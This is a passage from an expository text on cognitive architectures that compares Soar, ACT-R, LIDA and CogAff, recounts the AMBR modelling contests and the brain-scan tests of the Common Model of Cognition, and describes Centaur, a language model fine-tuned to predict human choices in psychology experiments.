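The grid helps identify what an agent lacks, but it is less useful for deciding exactly where a given architecture belongs. Soar's developers have also described Soar in three layers, with rules firing in parallel at the bottom, operator selection in the middle and impasse handling at the top. When a Soar agent compares imaginary moves in a water-jug puzzle, it does so after an impasse, so the comparison belongs to Soar's top layer. Sloman's scheme puts the same activity in the middle layer, as ordinary deliberation.

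Sloman acknowledged in 1996 that most of this was speculation. His group's programs were far behind its ideas, and he had not yet specified a complete working architecture. To test the ideas, the group wrote SimAgent, a toolkit for building agents with different combinations of layers and memories. One of its users, Catriona Kennedy, developed a design that probably doesn't exist in nature. Several programs monitor a computer system for intruders and also monitor one another, and each can restore the original code of any part that starts behaving abnormally. An intruder has to disable all of them at once to avoid detection. Kennedy's program shows that exploring possible designs can lead to useful ones that nobody would find by studying people.

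### Franklin's two loops

In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Stan Franklin (1997) adopts Sloman's proposal and adds a procedure. He argues that every agent architecture implies at least one theory, that the minds of people and animals work the same way as the architecture. A researcher can therefore use an architecture both to test the theory and to make something useful. Franklin sets out these two uses as parallel loops with the same first three steps.

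| Step | Science loop | Engineering loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design an architecture | Design an architecture |
| 2 | Write it as a program | Write it as a program |
| 3 | Experiment with the program to learn how the design works | Experiment with the program to learn how the design works |
| 4 | State the corresponding theory of cognition | Design a version that can solve real problems |
| 5 | Derive testable predictions | Build that version |
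| 6 | Test them on people or animals | Try it on real problems |
| 7 | Change the architecture to improve the theory | Change the architecture to improve performance |

Franklin expected the two loops to help each other. An engineer's improvement would suggest a new hypothesis about people, and a finding about people would rule out some of the engineer's options. His early example was Virtual Mattie, a program that corresponded with seminar organisers by email and sent out announcements. It combined a mechanism for choosing actions with a program for making analogies, both originally designed by other researchers.

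The loops are less tightly connected than the table suggests. Franklin notes that one theory usually permits many architectures, so a failed prediction at step 6 may be due to a programming choice rather than the theory. Success in the engineering loop is also weak evidence about people, as the goal stack showed. Franklin's group did not always reach step 6, and compared its LIDA agents with human results that other researchers had already published.

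Franklin also wanted researchers to explore and classify the whole space of architectures, and his paper shows how hard that would be. He compared several proposals for complete agents and was surprised by how little they had in common. He then tried to draw a general architecture, starting with boxes for input, processing and output. He added drives, perception, memory, attention, planning, communication and learning, until the diagram could no longer show all the connections. He wrote that "there seems to be no end," with emotions, meta-management and the global workspace still missing.

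### Refining one design

Soar's builders have described their aim more as improving one design than as exploring many. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2013) quote John Laird and two co-authors, who urge researchers to unify many findings in a single theoretical framework, then test and refine it. In *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding of thinking*, written with Lebiere, Paul Rosenbloom introduces his research as a search for ways to combine the core mechanisms needed for general human-like intelligence. Newell's call for rival unified theories comes closer to exploration, though he hoped the field would eventually settle on one.

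ACT-R's developers say they made changes such as removing the goal stack in response to evidence about people. Anderson's "rational" approach, like Sloman's, starts from the problems a mind has to solve, but Anderson applies it only to the human mind, while Sloman wants to know what other minds would result from other problems.

In *Exploring Design Space for an Integrated Intelligent System*, the Birmingham researchers Hawes, Wyatt and Sloman (2009) call Soar and ACT-R schemas, because each can be used to build many different agents that all share certain features. They see both architectures as occupying limited regions of design space. Refining Soar therefore explores design space, but only the region where every agent has Soar's decision cycle.

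Sloman also objects to Laird and Pat Langley's definition of an architecture as something fixed. He thinks that people's higher layers of control develop over many years, and that a theory of the mind has to explain how an architecture can grow. Laird and Langley could reply that the mechanism that builds the new layers is fixed and is the real architecture. This reply is consistent, but the architecture would then include very little, and most of the adult mind would count as learned.

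### One robot, three ways of sharing information

To measure the effect of an architectural choice in a working system, Hawes and colleagues kept the task and the components the same and changed only how the components were connected. They couldn't rely on results from existing programs, because other differences between the programs could hide any effect of the architecture. For example, researchers had built driving models in both ACT-R and another architecture, ICARUS, but different people had written them with different technology.

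Hawes and colleagues began with a robot that could handle objects and interact with people. In its first version, every component had a direct link to every other, which made it awkward for more than two of them to work on the same information. The researchers then divided the components into groups, each with a shared working memory. This solved the problem, but the vision group stored three-dimensional shapes while the language group stored logical interpretations of sentences, and neither could read the other's records. The researchers had to add a "binding" group that combined simplified versions of both into one description of the scene. They present this history as an informal example of how one design choice restricts the next.

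The experiment used a reduced version of the robot's software with three groups of components, for vision, binding and spatial reasoning. When an object appeared, the vision group detected its position and some of its visible features. The binding group made this information available to the rest of the system. The spatial group then calculated the object's position relative to any others. The researchers replaced some of the vision components with simulated ones so that they could run many trials automatically.

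They connected the same components in three ways:

- **Functional grouping:** components with related jobs shared a memory, as in the original robot.
- **One shared memory:** all the components used the same memory.
- **Full separation:** every component had its own memory.

Each time a component changed something in a memory, the system sent out a notice. Components ignored the notices they didn't need, but checking each one took work, which the researchers counted as filtering. They also counted one communication event for each memory read, memory write or notice, and an extra event if the information had to pass from one group to another.

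The team tested each arrangement in two configurations, one with only vision and binding and one that added spatial reasoning. Each of the six resulting systems ran twenty times on each of three simulated scenes, which contained one, two or three objects, for a total of 360 runs.

| Arrangement | Share of notices received that a component needed | Filtering work per useful notice | Average communication events per run |
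|---|---|---|---|
| Functional grouping | Between the other two | Lowest | Fewest |
| One shared memory | Lowest | Higher | About 2,000 more than functional grouping |
| Full separation | Highest | Higher, and close to one shared memory | About 4,000 more than one shared memory |

With full separation, each component receives little except what it requested, but the system has to check every notice against every component's requests before delivering it, and almost every exchange crosses a boundary between memories. A single shared memory has no boundaries, but every component receives every notice and has to do its own filtering. Functional grouping avoids much of both the filtering and the boundary crossing, since vision components mostly need notices from other vision components. The pattern was the same for all three scenes and both configurations.

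Hawes and colleagues conclude that functional grouping is a "sweet spot", but acknowledge that in such a simple example a mathematical argument could have established the result without any experiments. The experiment is valuable because it demonstrates a method that could also work for systems too complicated to analyse on paper. They did not test groupings that ignored function, which they expected to do worse. The underlying software was built for sharing, so the score for full separation may understate how well systems with true direct connections would perform.

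The researchers did not measure whether the robot performed better, either, because its abilities were too limited for success rates to be informative. Saving 2,000 events matters to someone building a robot only if communication is slowing the robot down, and the experiment does not show whether it was. The researchers suggest that future comparisons should include how often an agent reaches its goal, how easy it is to express a solution in the architecture, and how easily a designer can change it.

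The result also doesn't count against LIDA's broadcasts, because LIDA broadcasts only the winner of each competition, whereas the robot with one shared memory announced every change. A fair test would need a fourth arrangement in which notices compete, and the experimental set-up seems well suited to adding one. LIDA's builders could predict beforehand whether the competition would take less processing than the filtering it saves.

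### Four builders answer one questionnaire

Some researchers tried an easier way to compare designs, by asking their builders. At a workshop on artificial general intelligence in Washington in May 2006, Franklin suggested that LIDA, itself a design, could also serve as a general framework for discussing others. Ben Goertzel, who edited the proceedings with Pei Wang, turned Franklin's framework, with a few additions and changes, into a list of simple questions meant to apply to any design. Franklin, Goertzel, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich answered them, and the proceedings printed their answers unaltered in 2007.

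A shared set of questions partly solves the problem Franklin found in 1997, when each proposal for an agent seemed to describe a different part of the same subject. Readers can compare what four designers think about the same topic. But questions based on one architecture tend to cover the parts that architecture has, which makes designs built on other principles look incomplete or forces their builders to describe them in unfamiliar terms. Builders are also describing their own work, and LIDA's written description covered much more than its software implemented. The exercise helped people understand each other's designs but gave them no way to tell which design was better at anything.

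### Can anyone map the space?

Mapping the space of minds requires dimensions and a measure of distance, and researchers have not agreed on either. Whether Soar is closer to ACT-R than to LIDA, for example, depends on which features they choose to count. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software, argues that there are infinitely many of them, and surveys several competing ways to classify them. Franklin's diagram had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since every part he added was another way in which two agents could differ.

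Sloman never claimed to measure the distance between designs. He calls CogAff a first approximation, and he wants to describe trade-offs, which doesn't require such a measure. A biologist can explain what an animal gains and loses by having wings without calculating how far a bat is from a mouse. This defence is reasonable, but it means that "space" is largely a metaphor. The term becomes literal only when someone varies a single property, as Hawes and colleagues did with the number of groups.

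A more practical difficulty is that an agent's content hides the effect of its design, as TacAir-Soar's thousands of rules do. The Birmingham method deals with this by holding the content constant, but that was possible only because the group's software let researchers rearrange components without rewriting them. Researchers cannot compare Soar and ACT-R this way, because content written for one doesn't run in the other. *Comparative analysis of frameworks for knowledge-intensive agents* (Jones and Wray, 2006) avoids the problem by comparing four frameworks on paper, using common terms for how agents represent information, make commitments and reconsider them. Hawes and colleagues warn that a comparison on paper can miss problems that appear only when someone builds the system.

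An intermediate option is to let people build agents in different ways and give all the agents the same demanding task. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, a survey from the University of Edinburgh, describes a good example. In 1993 Toby Tyrrell created a simulated world in which a small animal had to eat, keep its body temperature steady, sleep at home at night, avoid two kinds of predator and mate as often as possible. A run could last ten simulated days, with thousands of decisions a day. Pattie Maes had argued that organising an agent's behaviour as a hierarchy would make it too slow to react. Her own design, a network in which actions gained strength from the agent's goals and perceptions, tended to dither between activities and did substantially worse in this world than all of the hierarchical designs Tyrrell tested.

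Another objection is that a handful of hand-built designs is a poor sample of the possibilities. Tyrrell's best design let every branch of the hierarchy influence each decision, and he claimed that this must be the best possible arrangement because it took every need into account. Bryson later built a simpler design, in which only a few high-level needs compete and the most urgent takes control, and it scored significantly better in the same world. This result disproved Tyrrell's claim, which depended on all the designs he had not tried. It did not affect his evidence against Maes's network, because that came from comparing two existing designs.

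The sample of architectures is small, and it is biased because researchers build what they already believe in. Bryson responds by looking at how architectures change after years of use. If groups with opposite starting points all add the same feature, it is probably useful. She finds three such features in agents that must do complex tasks in a changing world: a modular structure, a way to organise actions into sequences and hierarchies, and a parallel system that watches for dangers and opportunities.

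Some of the changes went against their designers' principles. Rodney Brooks built robots from simple behaviours that ran side by side and stored no information, so that the robots could never act on outdated information. One of them, Herbert, collected drinks cans, but whenever it reached for one, its arm blocked its camera's view of the can and it started searching again. Its builders had to add a timer that switched off the other behaviours until Herbert had picked up the can. Soar's developers began with independent rules, but when they moved into robotics they had to let programmers specify sequences of events directly. ACT-R's developers found they needed a hierarchical way of focusing attention before they could model mathematical skills.

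Brooks's group had started with quick reactions and needed more order. Shakey, an early robot, changed in the opposite direction. It started with complete plans worked out in advance but needed to react more quickly, so its builders developed a table that let it choose the next step of a plan based on what it saw, rather than on its memory of what it had already done.

This is better evidence than the popularity of any one architecture, because the designers had reasons to resist the changes they made. Bryson points out several weaknesses in this evidence. A useless feature can spread because it belongs to a successful architecture, and an architecture can survive on the support of a large community even if it lacks something important. Failed projects often go unpublished. She also has a stake in the conclusion, since her own designs use hierarchies.

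A further problem with Bryson's comparison to convergent evolution is that designers of architectures read each other's papers. Biologists find it impressive that bats and birds both have wings because the two groups evolved them independently. Soar's researchers, however, entered competitions against teams using Brooks's approach, and Bryson treats their three-layer diagram as part of a response to it. Some of the agreement she found therefore reflects influence. The agreement is strongest as evidence where a group can point to a specific failure that forced the change, such as Herbert losing sight of the can.

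## Can one theory cover the whole mind? Objections and two tests

Bryson looked for features that designers with opposite starting points had all ended up adding. Proponents of a whole-mind theory make a bolder claim, that one specified set of mechanisms underlies everything a mind does. Critics have objected that psychologists don't yet know enough to build such a theory, that no experiment could refute one, and that very different theories could explain the same behaviour. Two later projects tested architectures against shared human data, one with an air traffic control task and the other with brain scans.

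### Is it too early?

Herbert Simon had worked with Newell since the 1950s but did not share his enthusiasm for unified theories. He preferred models of moderate scope, such as EPAM, which he and Edward Feigenbaum began developing late in that decade. EPAM learns by growing a tree of tests that distinguish items from one another, and this mechanism reproduces many findings about how people memorise nonsense syllables. It doesn't model planning, movement or conversation. If it is wrong, psychologists can replace it without revising a theory of the rest of the mind.

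An earlier attempt at a general theory gives Simon's side some support. In the 1930s and 1940s Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, tried to derive behaviour in general from a set of postulates about habits and drives. Hull and his rivals could revise their postulates to fit almost any experiment that contradicted them, and psychologists eventually moved on without settling the main disputes. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice cited this precedent against Newell in their 1995 critical study of his book.

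Newell replied that waiting has a drawback, because small theories do not constrain each other. Suppose psychologists explain ten experiments with ten separate models, each with four adjustable numbers, for a total of forty. A single theory that covers the same experiments with ten adjustable numbers is far less flexible, and a value that suits a typing experiment may ruin the fit to a memory experiment.

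Soar's later history partly supports both men. Its developers took its memory for facts from ACT-R, whose researchers had worked out the mechanism in detailed studies of human recall. So a good mechanism can come from work on one ability and then spread, much as Simon wanted. But Soar's developers had to put the mechanism into a complete architecture to find out whether it would work alongside Soar's rules and impasses, as Newell argued.

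Two models built in the same architecture often cannot run together, which is a more serious problem for Newell. Each modeller fills the gaps in the architecture with whatever gets one task working, and these improvised parts can conflict. The architecture may then become a shared notation for the same scattered microtheories that Newell complained about in 1973. Rosenbloom mentions some exceptions, including Dario Salvucci's "supermodels", in which a single system has to account for behaviour in several domains. Such work is difficult because few systems have enough knowledge and skills for it.

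*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) lists cognitive architectures alongside neural networks and probabilistic models as attempts to explain a broad range of behaviour with a few principles, and reports that psychologists still debate how far such theories generalise and whether the evidence constrains them enough. Simon's caution was reasonable advice about where most psychologists should spend their time. It is weaker as an argument against anyone attempting a unified theory, since many of the incompatibilities Newell worried about only show up when somebody combines theories of separate abilities.

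### What would count as a refutation?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Newell's summary of his book in 1992 with a set of commentaries. Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce titled theirs "Soar as a world view, not a theory". Their complaint is understandable, because a modeller can write Soar rules for almost any behaviour, so when a Soar model fails, it is natural to conclude that the rules were wrong.

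Cooper and Shallice raised a related problem. Soar is a large computer program, and not every line of it is a claim about people. Nobody thinks neurons use Soar's method for finding matching rules quickly, but other features are harder to classify. When Tambe and his colleagues allowed each attribute only one value, so that learned rules would not slow an agent down, they might have been proposing that human memory has the same restriction, or they might only have been fixing the software. A psychologist would need to know which they meant in order to test Soar.

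This part of the objection has a practical answer. In 1992, a group that included Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom published a specification of Soar in Z, a mathematical notation for describing what a program must do without fixing how it does it. In 1996, Cooper, Shallice and two other researchers published a general method for separating a model's theoretical claims from the code that makes it run. Rosenbloom cites both as cases where an architecture approaches the precision of a set of equations. He also points out that a working program removes ambiguity. It does this for the program's behavior, but it can still leave unclear which parts of the program its builders would defend as psychology.

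Newell answered the charge of irrefutability by rejecting refutability as the standard. He followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists reasonably protect the core of a research programme and adjust the assumptions around it, as long as the adjustments keep leading to new discoveries. Newell compared a theory to a graduate student. A department that has admitted a student tries hard to help them succeed and doesn't throw them out after the first bad exam.

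Comparing theories to students only works if some theories do fail. Early Soar stored all long-term knowledge as rules and learned only by chunking, and those were definite claims about the mind. Its developers have since added two more long-term memories and a second way of learning. One could call this a refutation of the original theory, though they treated it as growth. In 2007, Cooper concluded that an architecture can make scientific progress without being directly refutable, but that Soar had followed Lakatos's principles only loosely. Because particular claims have failed while the project has kept its name, anyone who asks whether Soar is right has to specify which version and which claim they mean.

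### Different mechanisms, the same behaviour

In a 1960s experiment, Saul Sternberg gave people a few digits to memorise and then asked whether a particular digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Two explanations fit this result. The more obvious one is that people check the digits one at a time, so n digits take 38 × n milliseconds, or 152 milliseconds for four digits. The other is that people check all the digits at once, dividing a fixed amount of processing power among them. Each comparison then gets 1/n of the power and takes n times as long, so the whole set also takes 38 × n milliseconds.

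Serial versus parallel processing was one of the oppositions on Newell's 1973 list, and this kind of mimicry is one reason the debate has persisted. John Anderson made a broader version of the argument in 1978. He showed that a theory in which people think with mental pictures and one in which they think with sentence-like descriptions can make identical predictions about behaviour, if the theorist is free to adjust the processes that operate on the pictures or descriptions. He thought that only evidence about the brain might distinguish the two theories.

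None of this matters to an engineer, since two architectures that produce the same behaviour are equally good unless one is slower or harder to build. Psychologists need further evidence to choose between them. The two accounts of digit-checking predict the same average times, but versions of them can predict different amounts of variation in those times or different effects of interrupting a person. Testing a theory on many tasks also helps, because a rival that matches it on one task has to match it on all the others with the same settings. Neither approach is guaranteed to identify the better theory, but they suggest that a useful test would compare several architectures on one demanding task, using plenty of measurements from people.

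### Four models of an air traffic controller

The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for such a test around 2000, called Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR). A team at the research company BBN Technologies moderated it. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) describes the first round, which tested multitasking. People performed a simplified version of air traffic control, exchanging messages with aircraft and neighbouring controllers to keep planes moving without holds. Separate teams modelled the same job in ACT-R, in EPIC-Soar (Soar combined with EPIC's perceptual and motor components) and in two less widely used frameworks, COGNET/iGEN and D-COG. The moderators compared the models with the people on performance, reaction time and workload ratings.

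Four teams built models from four different theories, and all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data. The models handled multitasking in different ways, and all had some form of simulated body, though with varying realism. This is an example of the equivalence problem, since the data did not rule out any of the theories.

The contest also gave the teams a reason to extend their architectures, which was good for the field but makes the result harder to interpret. If a team adds a way of switching between tasks because the contest requires one, the model's success is evidence for the addition, and only indirectly for the team's original theory.

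The second round mostly converted the software to a military standard. The third added a learning problem. Gluck and Pew, in a later summary also called *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, explain that pilots now asked for permission to change altitude, and the controller had to learn from feedback which requests to accept. Aircraft varied in fuel remaining, size and the turbulence around them. Each property had two possible values, so there were eight kinds of aircraft. The correct answers followed one of three patterns from a classic 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins:

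- one property decided every case, for example if all requests in high turbulence were acceptable
- one property decided most cases, with exceptions to memorise
- no rule worked, so the controller had to learn the answer for each kind of aircraft separately

The controller also had to hand over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to neighbours while dealing with 16 altitude requests. Three patterns and three workloads made nine conditions, with ten people in each. After an hour's training, the participants worked through eight ten-minute scenarios. The models did the same scenarios and also had to rate their own workload.

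The teams received the human learning data as soon as BBN had collected it, while they were still building their models. Gluck and Pew therefore expected the models to fit the data fairly well, and a good fit would be weak evidence, for the reasons Roberts and Pashler gave. The harder part was a final transfer test of whether the models' predictions generalised. The organisers withheld the human transfer results until the modellers had committed to their predictions. Gluck and Pew announce the test in their summary but don't give its outcome.

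Even a clear winner on transfer would have left the main question open. The EPIC-Soar team reused their earlier air traffic model and attached SCA, a model of concept learning that other researchers had written in Soar. If the combination predicted transfer well, the credit might belong to Soar, to SCA, or to the people who thought of combining them. Separating these would require several teams working independently in each architecture, which multiplies the work. The human averages were also imprecise. If individuals' error rates in a condition varied by about 15 percentage points, an average over ten people would be uncertain by nearly 5 points, which could easily hide the difference between two decent models.

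Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2011) describe one of the later contests, which used Dynamic Stocks and Flows, a task in which people try to keep a tank of water at a target level while other flows disturb it. They discuss several ways to compare the models and what the contest implies for using architectures to build general artificial intelligence. Shared tasks like this one have to be narrow enough for every team to model, so they test only a small part of a theory of the whole mind.

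### A model the builders could agree on

If contests don't eliminate architectures, another option is to ask what the survivors have in common. Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom did this in a 2017 paper that proposed "a standard model of the mind", which researchers now usually call the Common Model of Cognition. It began as a rough consensus at a 2013 symposium. The three then extended it by comparing Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture in which Rosenbloom tries to get as many abilities as possible out of a single mathematical device, a network for combining probabilities. The Common Model's main claims are these:

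- The mind consists of a small number of general modules for perception, action, working memory, procedural memory (skills) and declarative memory (facts and events).
- The modules work in parallel and communicate through working memory.
- Procedural memory controls behaviour by changing what is in working memory. It selects one action per cycle, and a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people.
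- Complex activities such as planning come from many of these cycles in sequence and need no module of their own.
- Long-term memories store symbols together with numbers, such as how recently the person used a fact.
- Everything in long-term memory is learnable. Learning happens a little at a time, as a by-product of acting, and skills improve both through reward and through the merging of steps.

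Much of this is intentionally familiar from the earlier sections on Soar and ACT-R. The model leaves out anything the three architectures disagreed on or covered too little, so it has no account of emotion or of how people monitor their own thinking. It also isn't a program, so nobody can run it to see what it does, and Rosenbloom acknowledges that designs on paper easily become ambiguous.

The agreement is also less independent than it looks. Rosenbloom helped to create both Soar and Sigma, and Soar's memory for facts came from ACT-R. The three architects have compared ideas for decades, so their theories would be similar even if they were wrong. To test the shared theory, researchers needed evidence that none of the architects had used to develop it.

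### Testing the layout against brain scans

Andrea Stocco, Catherine Sibert and colleagues, including all three architects, looked for evidence of it in brain scans. They used Human Connectome Project data from about 200 young adults. While being scanned, the participants judged frightened and angry faces, gambled, followed stories and did sums, found the rule behind a set of shapes, watched shapes that seemed to interact socially, and remembered which picture they had seen two steps earlier.

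The researchers first matched each of the Common Model's five components to a region: the visual areas for perception, the motor cortex for action, the prefrontal cortex for working memory, the temporal lobe and hippocampus for declarative memory, and the basal ganglia for procedural memory. They then used a technique called dynamic causal modelling, which treats the brain as a set of regions pushing each other's activity up or down:

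dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity of the five regions, dy/dt is how fast it changes, x represents events in the task, and C sets how strongly those events drive each region. A is a grid of numbers giving each region's influence on each of the others. A theory of the brain's layout determines which entries in the grid may differ from zero. The computer adjusts those entries to match the scans as closely as possible, and the comparison then penalises layouts with more adjustable connections.

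The method can only compare layouts that someone has proposed, so Stocco and his colleagues compared the Common Model with six alternatives. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) describes them. In three, the other regions exchange signals only with a single hub, which is the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. In the other three, signals pass up a chain from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different point in each. The results, published in 2021, favoured the Common Model over all six across the tasks.

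The 2022 study repeated the comparison with 168 people lying still with no task. In place of task input, the researchers used eight slow waves, the slowest taking 100 seconds per cycle, and let each wave affect every region, so that a region's activity could be explained without its connections to other regions. The Common Model again ranked first. The strengths of its connections at rest had an average correlation of 0.83 with those during tasks, almost the same as the 0.84 between one task and another.

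Sibert and colleagues report that the evidence favoured the Common Model over each rival by odds of more than 10²⁵⁰ to 1. These odds are less overwhelming than they look, because the calculation assumes that everyone's brain has the same layout and multiplies the evidence from all 168 people. An average advantage of about 31 to 1 per person is enough to produce them. A second analysis, which allowed layouts to differ between people, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the most likely layout for a person in the sample. That is still strong evidence, but it does not mean that the model was the best one for 96.4% of people.

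As the same study describes it, the Common Model is roughly the rival layout with a prefrontal hub, plus a direct connection from perception to action. Its advantage over that rival therefore supports one connection, while its advantage over the others mostly supports placing the hub in the prefrontal cortex rather than elsewhere. Five regions allow 20 one-way connections, and so more than a million possible layouts, of which the researchers compared seven. Sibert and colleagues accept that their model is only the best so far. They cite a later attempt to derive a network from the scans without assuming one first. That network resembled the Common Model more than it resembled the rivals, but it also had extra connections, probably related to memory for events.

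Supporters of the Common Model have already improved on the layout that beat its rivals. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* (Sibert, Hake and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the model on the same six tasks. In one, the basal ganglia act directly on the prefrontal cortex. In another, they adjust how strongly perception and declarative memory influence that region. The third version, which allowed both, fitted best in all six tasks.

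Laird and his co-authors write in Social Science Space that the brain results extend the model considerably, "beyond cognitive considerations to include the organization of the brain itself." Rosenbloom stresses that the prediction needed no rules, facts or working program. The model's layout alone fitted the scans better than standard ideas from neuroscience. This is therefore one of the few tests of an architecture whose result a modeller could not have improved by writing better rules.

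But the model's generality, which makes it hard to refute, also makes the scans a weak test of it. They bear on only the first two or three claims in the list above, not on the 50-millisecond cycle, the merging of steps or the mixture of symbols and numbers. They also give no reason to prefer Soar to ACT-R, because both architectures agree with the layout. Almost any theory with a central working memory would have predicted something close to it.

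### A good overall fit with poor parts

The most serious criticism came from one of the researchers who had done the earlier work. In *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* (2025), Steffen and Sibert pointed out that everyone had compared the layouts on their overall fit, not on how well each region matched. They repeated the test on 100 people watching the interacting shapes, and the Common Model won again. They then tested whether the predicted activity in each region was any closer to the real signal than a flat line at the signal's average.

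| Component | People for whom the Common Model beat a flat line (of 100) | Range for the six rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 94 | 95–97 |
| Working memory | 54 | 48–58 |
| Action | 45 | 39–43 |
| Procedural memory | 9 | 4–9 |
| Declarative memory | 5 | 5–10 |

Only two people had a good match in all five regions. Four had none, and 88 had between one and three. On this measure the Common Model was no better than the rival models, and two of them did slightly better on average.

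The result is most damaging to the Common Model's account of procedural and declarative memory. Any theory of the brain has regions for seeing and moving. The Common Model, a product of Soar and ACT-R, is distinctive because it separates these two memories and specifies how each connects to working memory. For more than nine people in ten, the method had almost no signal for the two memories. Steffen and Sibert suggest some reasons that would not count against the model. The basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, and a region that is equally active in both conditions of a task will show no difference between them.

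They do not think their findings invalidate the earlier results, since a region with a weak signal may still be detectable through its effects on its neighbours. But they say the Common Model may win because it has slightly more connections than the other layouts. The comparison is supposed to correct for that, but nobody has checked whether the correction works when several regions fit badly. They propose generating random layouts with the same number of connections as the Common Model to see whether those win too. Until someone does this, the brain scans offer moderate support for a prefrontal hub and very little for the rest of the model.

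Some researchers have begun to take the layout as given. Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, used it as a framework to study people with Parkinson's disease. As they note, estimates of any one connection depend on the network around it, so a mistake in the Common Model would carry over into the medical findings.

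### Why there is no shared benchmark

Neither AMBR nor the brain scans became a standard that every new architecture had to meet. Rosenbloom, after more than forty years in the field, writes that there has been "essentially no success" in developing useful benchmarks for progress. His main explanation is that every architecture is incomplete in its own way. One lacks imagery, another lacks language, and a third cannot learn from reward. A test broad enough to be interesting will demand something that most of them lack, so any test they can all attempt will be as narrow as the water tank.

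He contrasts this with large language models, which share so much content that their developers can give them all the same exam. He is comparing individual systems rather than the architectures they are built on. A typical Soar or ACT-R system has the knowledge for only one job, whereas he thinks each language model has learned enough to attempt almost any question, even though it has fewer of the mechanisms a mind needs.

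Incompleteness can't be the whole explanation. A decathlon works even if some athletes can't pole-vault, because they score zero for that event and everyone can see the gap. A benchmark with zeros in it would have been embarrassing but similarly informative. Anderson and Lebiere took this approach when they graded their own theory, giving it low marks where it had little to offer.

The work needed to attempt a test probably mattered as much. A language model can attempt a new test within minutes of its publication, whereas an architecture needs someone to write the knowledge for each task by hand, as each AMBR team did, so its score partly measures the programmer's work. The builders also had different aims. A shared benchmark would have had to measure either human likeness or competence, or report them separately, and few groups had much reason to spend months preparing for a measure they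 didn't care about.

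## Centaur: a language model trained to predict human choices

Given an experiment's instructions in English, Centaur predicts what a participant will choose. Nobody has to write rules for each new experiment, which avoids the work that made contests like AMBR so expensive. Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at the German research centre Helmholtz Munich, built it with a large international team. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, present it as a step towards the unified theory that Newell wanted. Their method was almost the opposite of his, since they began with a large body of human behaviour and proposed no mechanisms to explain it.

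### Ten million choices in plain text

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In some experiments people memorised lists of words, and in others they worked out which of two slot machines paid better. The researchers transcribed each experiment into English by hand. Each document contains the instructions, then everything one participant saw and chose during a session. This format excludes experiments that lose too much when put into words. Most of the data concern learning and decision-making, and the participants came disproportionately from rich Western countries.

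Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. They left all of those parameters unchanged and added small sets of trainable numbers, called adapters, to the model's layers. The calculation in each layer became:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the information entering the layer and W is the grid of frozen weights. L₁ and L₂ are two narrow grids of new numbers, and α sets how much they contribute. The new numbers amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, or roughly 100 million, so Centaur in effect has Llama's architecture with slightly different content. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, not errors in predicting the instructions or feedback.

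### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a participant must choose between a left and a right slot machine. Centaur reads the session so far and gives the left machine a probability of 80%. Its prediction scores −ln(0.8), or 0.22, if the participant chooses left, and −ln(0.2), or 1.61, if the participant chooses right. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.69. This measure, the negative log-likelihood, heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The researchers averaged it over all the choices in a test.

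They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table compares it with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
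| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's score on new participants is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The margin is modest, but Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model.

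The new cover story, which replaced spaceships with magic carpets, tested whether Centaur had merely learned to associate certain words with certain choices. In the original version, participants pick one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other, and the amount of treasure on each planet changes over time. If a participant finds treasure after a rare detour, one who simply repeats successful actions will take the same ship again. One who thinks about the routes will take the other ship, because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. Psych-101 contained the spaceship version but not the later carpet version, and Centaur predicted choices in both.

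The large gap in the third row is less impressive because the specialised model did little better than guessing among three options, which scores 1.10. Binz's team had taken the model's parameters from a two-option task, and those parameters did not carry over. Centaur did better than Llama in the logic test, even though the team had kept similar problems out of the training data. Scores tend to be higher when there are more possible answers, so the last row cannot be compared directly with the others. Centaur also predicted choices in six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

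Centaur's advantage over the specialised models comes partly from how they were compared. Each specialised model had one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions to that person's habits.

### Response times and brain scans

Centaur learned only to predict choices, but its predictions also contained information about how quickly people responded. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate nearly four million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation with Centaur's uncertainty, compared with 77% with the specialised models' and 75% with Llama's. They had to fit the relationship between uncertainty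 and response time to the data, so Centaur did not predict response times by itself.

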